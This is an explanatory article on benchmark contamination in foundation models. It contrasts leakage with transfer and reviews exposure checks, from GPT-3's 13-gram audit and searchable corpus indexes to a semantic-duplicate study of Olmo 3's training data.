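# Was the Test Domain in the Training Data? Exposure Checks on Foundation Models and the Difference Between Transfer and Leakage

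## Pre-training, test domains and the kinds of exposure

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a broad collection of data and then apply to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Others classify photographs, forecast electricity demand or analyse protein sequences.

That first, general round of training is called pre-training, and its data is the pre-training corpus. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Image models train on other tasks. OpenAI's CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, was trained to match pictures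 with their captions, 32,768 at a time. Models learn to translate or recognize flowers from regularities in the corpus, without anyone programming in these abilities. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read.

Researchers evaluate pre-trained models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Each benchmark draws on a test domain, a kind of material such as sketches, daily rainfall or competition mathematics. In a zero-shot test, the model has had no training aimed at the task, so a good score seems to show that its abilities extend beyond what it was trained on.

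"Zero-shot" means different things to different researchers. In image recognition it used to mean recognising categories of object that were missing from the training data. The CLIP paper widened it to cover whole unseen datasets, as a proxy for unseen tasks. In forecasting the claim is narrower, because the task stays the same and only the series of measurements is new. Each use assumes that something was absent from the training data. When that data is scraped from the web, the assumption has to be checked, and an exposure check is an attempt to do so.

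### Why tests and training data overlap

Training and test data can overlap without anyone intending to cheat. Only public sources such as web crawls, code repositories and open data archives hold enough material for pre-training, and people who build benchmarks use the same sources because they also need plentiful, free data. They then publish the benchmark on the web, often with its answers, and the next crawl collects it.

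In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced which datasets the developers of 22 forecasting models had used, and for what purpose. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train any of the 22 models. One dataset of Australian electricity demand served as pre-training data for two models and as a supposedly unseen test for two others, so comparing all four on it would mean very little.

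### Degrees of exposure

The claim that a test was in the training data can be partly true in several ways. Suppose a benchmark tests a forecasting model on the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, during the market crash of early 2020. The model receives the values up to mid-February and has to predict the rest.

- The corpus may hold an exact copy: the same series, with the values for March included.
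- It may hold a near-copy, such as the same series under another file name or averaged by week. Meyer and colleagues found real cases of this. One dataset in circulation is a subset of the Australian electricity record with every value divided by a thousand.
- It may hold a semantic duplicate, which looks different but is equivalent in content. Here that could be the price of a fund that tracks the index. None of the figures match, yet the one series gives away the other.
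- It may hold closely tied data, such as Germany's DAX index for the same weeks. The pandemic hit both markets at once, so a model trained on the DAX can reproduce the shape of the American crash with no grasp of American shares. Meyer and colleagues use this very pair to explain indirect leakage; two rain gauges under the same storm would do as well.
- Or it may hold material from the same domain only, say share indices from other decades. Such data shows how markets tend to move and contains nothing about March 2020.

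Exact copies and near-copies are item exposure, and the old share indices are domain exposure. Semantic duplicates and closely tied data fall in between.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. One of their test items asks for a function that turns a list of lists into a single flat list. In a public training corpus, they found a function that does the same job by a different method and has a differently worded description, so a search for matching strings would miss it.

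Researchers disagree about where "contamination", the usual term in the literature, begins on this scale. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, reserve it for material that gives some signal of the right answer to at least one test item. This includes a reworded copy but generally excludes test questions without their answers and training on related datasets. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a much broader definition, which includes any training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a benchmark after a random split. A contamination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

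### The effect as a difference between two scores

Finding the material is one thing; working out what it did to the score is another. Write *C* for the corpus, *X* for the exposed material and *T* for the test. Then:

effect of exposure = score on *T* after training on *C* − score on *T* after training on *C* without *X*

An unexposed control is a model trained without *X* but otherwise identical to the model being tested. If the tested model scores 70 and the control scores 64, exposure to *X* added 6 points.

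The answer depends on what *X* contains. If *X* is only the copies of the test items, the difference after removing it measures item exposure, but if *X* is every share index, the difference measures domain exposure, which could be far larger. Removing a lot of data also shrinks the corpus, so a careful experimenter replaces it with neutral data.

The difference can include both leakage, the part of a score that would be lost on new items, and transfer, which is what the model learned from *X* that carries over to new cases. Separating the two requires running both models again on fresh items and seeing how much of the difference remains.

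For most models of interest, there is no control model trained without the test material, mainly because pre-training is too expensive to do twice. In 2021, the largest conventional image network in the CLIP project took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, note that cost kept the developers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from running a controlled experiment on its contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, say that retraining all the models they compared would be infeasible as well as too expensive. Building a control also requires finding the test material in the corpus so that it can be withheld, and outsiders usually cannot see the corpus.

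Small models can be retrained from scratch on a decontaminated corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports doing this with a language model of 1.34 billion parameters, to test whether leaked items explained the advantage of a new way of choosing training text. The test found no sign that they did, but the decontamination relied on shared runs of thirteen words, so reworded items could have remained in the corpus.

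### Three routes around the missing score

One way to check for exposure is to search the training corpus, which requires access to it. The classic method, used by GPT-3's developers, is to look for long runs of words that also occur in the test. A search can show that test material was present, but not how it affected the model. If the search finds nothing, the corpus may still contain test material in a form that the search doesn't count as a match.

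When the training corpus is secret, researchers use the model's behaviour to guess whether an item was in it, which is called membership inference. Some look at the probabilities the model assigns to a test item, on the theory that it will assign higher probabilities to text from its training data than to comparable text from elsewhere. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random exposed item a higher score than a random unexposed one. For example, suppose three exposed items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unexposed items score 0.7 and 0.3. The exposed item scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

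The figure is trustworthy only if the unexposed items are well chosen. If they are all newer than the exposed ones, the detector may be separating the items by age rather than by exposure.

A blunter test is to check whether the model writes out benchmark items it has not been shown in its input. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some public models that have only been pre-trained do this, reproducing whole items with their answers. This is hard to explain without some kind of exposure, but the training data need not have contained an exact copy. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model on text they controlled, and it completed 74.4% of one set of sequences word for word although none had appeared verbatim in its training.

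Questioning a model can also give a rough estimate of how much exposure affected its results. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's results on original test items and on paraphrases of them, and calibrates the gap on 74 models with known exposure. The comparison assumes that any gain from exposure disappears when the wording changes.

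The remaining method is to train models with the material withheld or added, though these are usually smaller than the models people care about. Wei and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus with test items and other texts inserted. They inserted each item a random number of times, from 0 to 256. Because of this randomisation, items with 256 copies are on average no easier than items with none, so any gap in performance comes from the copies. Studies of finished models lack this randomisation, so it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was frequent. Wei and colleagues' models are less realistic, however, since the largest was trained on 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of Llama 3's training data.

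### Present, memorised, raised the score

Training experiments have shown that exposure to test data, memorisation of it and a higher score because of it, which people often conflate, do not always occur together. Magar and Schwartz trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from a sentiment test. They included half of the test items in the corpus and left out the other half. Memorisation was how much better the model filled in missing labels for the included items than for the others, straight after pre-training. Exploitation was how much better it did on the included items in the actual task, after further training for that task. With 200 copies of the labelled data, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. In another run, with 100 copies in a much larger body of Wikipedia text, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation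 was less than one point.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a similar gap for problems where the model has to write out a whole solution. They pre-trained separate models on corpora with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to about ten copies, the models solved hardly more problems than those trained without the test. At around a hundred copies, the score rose sharply. Yet even a single copy made the models markedly better at predicting the text of the test, so exposure had a measurable effect at levels where it barely changed the score. These models had at most 344 million parameters, and the threshold may well be different for larger ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk, with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions, measured a gain of about one point from four copies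 and 19 points from 144.

Whether the gain survives a change of wording seems to depend on what the model learned. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the problems or changed the numbers in them, the entire gain disappeared. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found that the gain survived paraphrasing. Singh wrote programming tasks with four possible answers, where the correct one depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh then gave two versions of each model extra training, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task could be scored with and without exposure. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and the average gain was about 6.3 points on both the original and the paraphrased tasks.

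This is likely because Schaeffer's models had memorised long solutions, while Singh's had learned a short association that still applied after the rewording. Comparing originals with paraphrases would have revealed the memorised solutions but almost none of Singh's effect. However, Singh's percentages should not be subtracted from benchmark scores, because the tasks were built so that ability could not help and the exposure came in concentrated extra training after pre-training.

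### Is domain exposure a fault?

Everyone agrees that test items should stay out of the corpus. About other material from the test domain there is a real dispute.

On one view, the purpose of pre-training is to learn the domain. Someone who wants rainfall forecasts, for example, has no reason to prefer a model trained without rainfall data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues hold that preparing a model for the kind of task it will face is "not a malpractice" and is probably unavoidable. Palavalli and colleagues exclude training on related data from their definition of contamination. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work, argues that for foundation models it is enough to study shifts in the mix of familiar kinds of data, partly because people usually train the model further on any new kind they encounter.

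*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP's training data contained many drawings and paintings. Many researchers had taken the model's success on such images as evidence that it could generalize beyond its training domain. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained it on photographs alone, much of this ability disappeared, and they concluded that web-scale training had created an "illusion" of out-of-domain generalization.

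Much of this disagreement is about which claim is being made, and both sides can be right. If the training corpus contained sketches, a model may still handle sketches well, but its results on them don't show that it can handle kinds of picture it never met. Palavalli and colleagues concede that training on a task may violate the assumption behind a zero-shot test.

But even if domain exposure is legitimate, it can make comparisons between models misleading, because some models get more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 language models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones of equal training compute by 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave every model the same extra training on the type of task, the lead shrank to about half a point on each test. This suggests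 that the newer models did better mostly because they had already had more of that training.

The benefit of exposure to a domain also varies. Palavalli and colleagues found that, for summarization with the older model GPT-2 Large, other examples from the same dataset helped about as much as the test items themselves, while for question answering the test items tended to help more. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a newer model on the corpus texts most similar to a reasoning benchmark, excluding duplicates, and its accuracy barely changed. For images, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that adding a domain to the training data does not always help the model with kinds of objects that were not shown in that domain during training.

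## GPT-3: searching the training text for test questions

Most later searches of training data descend from OpenAI's audit of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Much of the model's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team expected that text to contain test questions. They tried to remove them and, when that partly failed, tried to measure the effect of those that remained.

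The GPT-3 researchers compared test items with training documents using 13-grams, which are runs of thirteen consecutive words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For example, the test item "The farmer put the ladder against the barn so that she could reach the roof" has fifteen words, so it contains three 13-grams, beginning at its first, second and third words. If any of them also occurs in a training document, the item and the document overlap.

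Before training, the team searched the corpus for 13-grams that also occurred in a benchmark. They cut out each match and a 200-character window around it, and dropped any document that this split into more than ten pieces. They ignored 13-grams found in more than ten documents, since most were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. An earlier version of the filter had deleted a whole document after one match, so an entire book could be removed because a Wikipedia article in a benchmark quoted a line from it.

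A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team therefore searched again, this time to flag test items that overlapped with the corpus. One matching run of words anywhere in the corpus was enough to flag an item. They used runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on how short a benchmark's items were, and shorter runs for word puzzles. The search was deliberately broad. Training used only 40% of the Common Crawl documents that had passed the quality filter, but the search also covered documents that GPT-3 never trained on.

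They then compared GPT-3's score on each whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged items alone. A lower score on the unflagged items would suggest that exposure had inflated the result. Here are six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Flagged items | Score on flagged | Score on unflagged | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 526 of 1,838 (29%) | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
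| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 164 of 273 (60%) | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| RACE-m (school reading exams) | 366 of 1,436 (25%) | 53.0 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 8,898 of 9,536 (93%) | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| QuAC (dialogue about a passage) | 7,315 of 7,353 (99%) | 44.3 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| Anagrams 2 (unscrambling words) | 705 of 10,000 (7%) | 76.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 |

Leaving out the flagged items lowered the PIQA score by 3 points and the Winograd score by 2.4. The paper's main text says 45% of Winograd was flagged, but the counts in its appendix give 60%. When the team read the Winograd matches, they found that 132 of the puzzles were in the training text, in a different format from the test. They marked the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk. They withheld results on five other tests, four of them based on Wikipedia, because almost all the test text was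 in the training text.

The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but on most benchmarks the score hardly changed when the flagged items were removed. Brown and colleagues concluded that either the search flagged far too many items or exposure had little effect on scores.

### Leakage or easier questions?

The comparison has a serious weakness, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a search flags 200 of them. The model answers 180 of the flagged items correctly (90%) and 560 of the other 800 (70%). Its overall score is 74%, only 4 points above its score on the unflagged items.

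- Perhaps the flagged items are as hard as the rest. A model that had never seen them would then get 140 right, so the other 40 correct answers are leakage and the score should have been 70%.
- Perhaps the flagged items are easier, because simple and familiar questions turn up more often on the web. A model that had never seen them would also get 180 right. There is no leakage, and 74% was the correct score all along.

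The model's results are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which one is true. Even a gap of zero doesn't rule out leakage. If the flagged items were harder, an unexposed model might get only 50% of them right. Exposure could raise that to 70%, the same as on the other items. The comparison would then show no gap, even though leakage had added 4 points to the overall score. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely, because many gaps were close to zero and small models showed much the same gaps as large ones.

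Flagged questions can differ in difficulty from the rest, which distorts a comparison of scores. GPT-3 did twice as well on the flagged anagrams, but the matches were mostly palindromes and other easy cases such as "kayak = kayak", rather than solved puzzles. On RACE-m the flagged questions seem to have been harder, since GPT-3 did worse on them.

It also matters how the gap is reported:

score on all − score on unflagged = share flagged × (score on flagged − score on unflagged)

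For PIQA, this is 0.29 × 10.6, or about 3 points. The overall score therefore drops only modestly, even though the two groups of items differ greatly. Brown and colleagues suspected that the difference was due to difficulty, since the people who wrote PIQA had used web pages that were in the training data, and items copied from those pages may be easier. They noted that a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. This is some evidence for their explanation, but the smaller model had trained on the same kind of data and still had about 7 billion parameters. Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, described above, found measurable gains from exposure in a model with 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove their explanation.

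*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) adds a check to this comparison. It repeatedly removes the same number of items at random to see how often the score drops as much as it does when the flagged items are removed. On the two spoken question-answering tests it checked, the drop was within the range of chance. Random removal helps with small samples, such as the two items that the GPT-3 search flagged in one analogy test, both of which the model got right. However, it doesn't account for flagged items being easier or harder than the rest.

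Comparing several models on the same questions helps more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-gram with the training data, because both came from a pool of problems that the script's author had assumed was only for testing. Removing those questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points across differently trained versions of the model. The spread would probably not be so wide if the removed questions were merely easier, although easier questions may affect the scores of stronger and weaker models differently.

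The paraphrase test in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* avoids the problem of questions differing in difficulty, because it compares each question with a reworded version of itself rather than with other questions. The cleanest solution is an unexposed control, and the Chronos case below comes close to providing one.

### False matches and missed copies

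A match does not necessarily reveal an answer. DROP asks questions about a passage it supplies. The search flagged 93% of its items, but every matching document the team checked contained the passage without the questions and answers. Since the test gives GPT-3 the passage, having seen it in training offers little unfair advantage. The unflagged 7% probably came from a slightly different kind of text, which would explain why GPT-3 scored lower on them. QuAC had the same kind of false match, but GPT-3 scored almost 10 points higher on its 38 unflagged items than on the rest.

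Cleaning up the text before the search can also create false matches. In one puzzle, GPT-3 had to remove symbols inserted into a word. The search ignored those symbols, so it flagged 86% of the items, but this did not affect the score.

Missed copies are harder to count because the search doesn't flag them. If a web page puts the farmer's ladder against a "wall" instead of a "barn", none of the three 13-grams match, because each includes the changed word. The search also misses full paraphrases, as the Olmo 3 case shows, and translations, which share almost no word sequences with the original. It can miss a maths problem if one copy writes a fraction in words and the other in symbols. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* dealt with translation by searching in both languages, because its corpus included the English originals of its training questions. It found no matches with its English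 tests, but the search would not have caught rewordings in either language.

### Choosing what counts as an overlap

Other developers adopted the method but changed the rule. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists several versions. For PaLM, Google's researchers flagged an item if at least 70% of its eight-word runs occurred in the training data. OpenAI used 50-character strings for GPT-4. Meta used runs of more than ten tokens for Llama 2 and allowed up to four mismatches. Because the rules differ, *Excess Separability* (2026) warns against directly comparing GPT-3's audit with a later study of another web corpus.

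In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models (four sizes of Meta's first Llama and three of Pythia, an open research model). For each measure they calculated an "estimated performance gain", the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the unflagged items, as was done for GPT-3. They judged a measure by how reliably it picked out items on which the models did better.

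The best measure was the length of the longest single match as a share of the item. Adding up all matches, as earlier checks had done, can make an item look exposed because scattered fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of" occur in unrelated documents. The longest match produced a statistically significant gain in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, against 33 to 37 for the other measures. Short runs also worked better than long ones. With the largest Llama on PIQA, one measure found some overlap in 67.9% of items using runs of eight tokens, but in only 33.8% using runs of ten.

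Under the best rule for each benchmark, the estimated gains for the largest Llama (65 billion parameters) were 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on the programming test HumanEval. Singh and colleagues concluded that many developers had underestimated the effect of exposure because their searches missed too much or flagged too many harmless items.

These gains do not establish leakage, however, because a rule that happened to flag easy questions would also produce a large, reliable gap, and the selection procedure would favour it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their results as correlational. A single match is also hard to judge. In one of their examples, a maths problem mentions "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest training text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. They count the problem as probably exposed, partly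 because the two larger Llamas solved it and the two smaller ones did not, but that could also be because larger models are better at arithmetic.

It seems likely that part of the estimated gain comes from easier questions rather than leakage. Singh and colleagues found that when the search ignored phrases that occur only once in the corpus, it missed items on which models did better. If that advantage were all leakage, a single occurrence would often be enough to cause it. Yet in Bordt and Pawelczyk's training experiment, a handful of copies barely raised the score. *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?* reports that models can forget even 144 copies if enough other training follows. Those models had at most 1.6 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may learn more from each copy.

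### Searchable copies of the web

GPT-3's developers had to process their whole corpus to run their audit, but researchers can now query many open corpora in seconds. The search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them without reading the rest of the corpus. Its index covered 5 trillion tokens, and on one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens the engine counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

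Such an index was expensive to store because it was several times larger than the text itself. With earlier methods, storing an index of the whole internet would have cost about $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead indexed 83 terabytes of text with a compressed index common in bioinformatics, which takes up 44% as much space as the text.

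To check a benchmark, Xu and colleagues cut each test question into overlapping 50-character strings and call the question "dirty" if at least 80% of those strings occur in the corpus. Their public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists 28.4% of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 40.1% of SQuAD, a reading test, as dirty in DCLM-baseline, an open corpus selected from a decade of web crawls. For reading tests, however, the search looks for the passages, so the SQuAD matches may be false, as they were for DROP.

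Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. About 1% were false matches, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated dialogue. Because most of the matches included the answer, they were more serious than the passages found in GPT-3's training data.

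The choice of matching rule still determines the result. Both teams searched the Pile, an open corpus. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items in HumanEval or Big Bench Hard, while Singh and colleagues found substantial overlap in both, because their rule could count an item when a match covered around a tenth of it or less. Xu and colleagues' search is also case-sensitive and exact. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine for corpora of similar size that tolerates substituted, inserted and missing words.

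None of this reveals much about a model whose training corpus is secret. The share of dirty items in GSM8K, the school mathematics test, was 0.7% in one Common Crawl release from 2025, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. An outsider who doesn't know which releases a developer used can't tell which figure applies. Developers also discard most of what they collect. GPT-3's team reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. Some developers remove test questions too. The team behind Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, deleted every training item that shared a ten-word run with a test. Developers may also add books, licensed material or synthetic text that no public index covers. Searching a public corpus therefore can't show whether the model saw a particular test item.

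Some researchers search the web instead of the training text. *INS-ActBench* (2026), a test of actuarial knowledge, searched Google for 13-word runs from a sample of its questions and found the official source page among the top ten results for 6.88% of them. This measures how easy the questions are to find online today, which is only loosely related to what a particular model was trained on.

The training data is often unavailable even for models that anyone can download. *WinoWhat* (2025) tested five families of models on WinoGrande, a larger successor to Winograd, but could check the training data of only two, Pythia and the first Llama. For Llama it found no significant difference between flagged and unflagged items. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are an exception, since *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches everything they trained on, from pre-training to the final tuning. For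 the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that is about 4.6 trillion tokens, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listing.

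## Olmo 3: reworded test questions in an open training set

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, the 2025 generation of the open OLMo models, for reworded test questions. They searched by meaning because string searches miss these questions. They then trained models on reworded test questions to measure how much the scores rose.

Olmo 3's pre-training used Dolma 3, a very large general corpus, and Dolmino, a smaller one of higher quality. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, used about 2 million prompts with sample answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

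The search covered four benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of short Python tasks that a beginner could solve
- CodeForces, 468 problems from programming competitions
- MuSR, 250 murder mysteries in which the model has to work out which of two suspects did it
- ZebraLogic, 1,000 puzzles in which a list of clues determines how to fill in a grid

### Searching by meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*:

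cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths when they are drawn as arrows. The result is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles.

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they found the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of the five datasets. They took 100 of these, either the closest or a random selection, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each text posed the same task as the test item or a harder task that included it. They then rechecked the flagged pairs with a stronger Gemini model.

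The judge is necessary because pairs with similar embeddings often share only a topic. Almost no pairs below a similarity of about 0.35 were duplicates. Above 0.8, 60% to 85% were, so many of the closest matches were still not duplicates.

In one MBPP task, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the goal is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any unbroken stretch. In "1100100" the best stretch is "00100", with a surplus of three. In the matching training text, the input is a list of integers, and the goal is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch. The two descriptions share almost no wording, but if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first task becomes a case of the second, and the same short algorithm solves both.

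To check the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge detected at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled equivalent or identical. When the test item was a special case of the training item, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the pairs in any non-duplicate category as duplicates.

### How much the search found

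Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate among the texts examined, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The CodeForces figure depends heavily on the depth of the search, and it was only 28.4% when the researchers looked at just the single closest text to each problem.

They call these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only a sample of the pre-training data. For CodeForces, though, false positives could matter too. With up to 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets, the judge may have examined as many as 234,000 pairs, of which 1,150 were confirmed as duplicates. A false-positive rate of half a percent would produce about that many. The judge made no such error on the 46 hand-labelled CodeForces pairs that were merely related or unrelated, but 46 pairs are too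 few to rule out a rate that low. The second judge presumably removed some mistakes, and about a quarter of the confirmed pairs were near-verbatim or plainly reworded copies, so the corpus certainly contains some CodeForces duplicates. Still, the 76% is less reliable than the 100% for MBPP.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers had reported results on this benchmark, and have since corrected the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely cause. However, the score had already risen by more than 10 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies, so the later rise could also have come from ordinary improvement.

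Some reworded items may have entered through synthetic data. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post by the engineer who led the model's post-training for programming, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote problems from various open datasets and supplied a solution and test cases for each, producing 187,000 training examples. If one of those datasets contained a test problem, a string search would have missed the rewritten version. The post doesn't say that this happened, but it does say that the team used MBPP to measure progress during development and that the procedure worked well for raising MBPP scores.

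### What the usual filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word match (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
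| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo's developers had already decontaminated the data, so many of the easy matches were probably gone before the search began. The table therefore shows what such filters leave behind, which matters to anyone relying on a "decontaminated" corpus. Its percentages don't measure how well the filters work on raw data.

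Most developers check for shared wording. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at nine model releases, and every method the developers named was of this kind. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a semantic check without describing it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search for shared eight-word runs that found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its data. It states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items, so the true overlap could be higher.

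NVIDIA has begun to do more to find benchmark questions in its training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes checking post-training data against 30 benchmarks, using two similarity measures to select possible matches and a language model to verify each one. Part of the stated motive is that developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model during training, so inflated scores can lead them to pick a worse one.

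### Training on duplicates of half a test

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and gave the finished Olmo 3 model a small amount of extra training, called fine-tuning, on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark meant to test related abilities.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they generated a new story from the logical outline behind each mystery, and in some versions they also changed clues that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, shuffled them or swapped categories, for example replacing colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote different solutions. They also tried exact copies, and texts from Olmo's corpus that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates.

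| Extra training on | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| same outline, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
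| reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, although the model had trained on duplicates of only one. The control score hardly moved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

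The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered duplicates made the model worse. Training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised the score on the other half, but about half of the full test was already in Olmo 3's training data, including many of the supposedly unseen puzzles.

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by almost 12 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. That looks like ordinary transfer between two tests of Python programming. An earlier draft of the paper, *soft contamination*, posted on a co-author's website, suggests that the duplicates were varied enough to force the model to generalize. The gain on the unseen half of MBPP was only 7.2 points, and the two scores it was calculated from each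 had a standard error of 3.4 points, so it could be due to chance.

### Between memorising and generalizing

The model can't have memorised the answers to the unseen mysteries, since it never trained on them or on duplicates of them. Yet it doesn't seem to have improved at detective stories in general. Whether the 20-point gain counts as leakage or transfer therefore depends on what counts as a new case. The gain carries over to new mysteries from the same generator, so the model is better for someone who needs to solve exactly those. But if the benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning about evidence, most of the gain is misleading.

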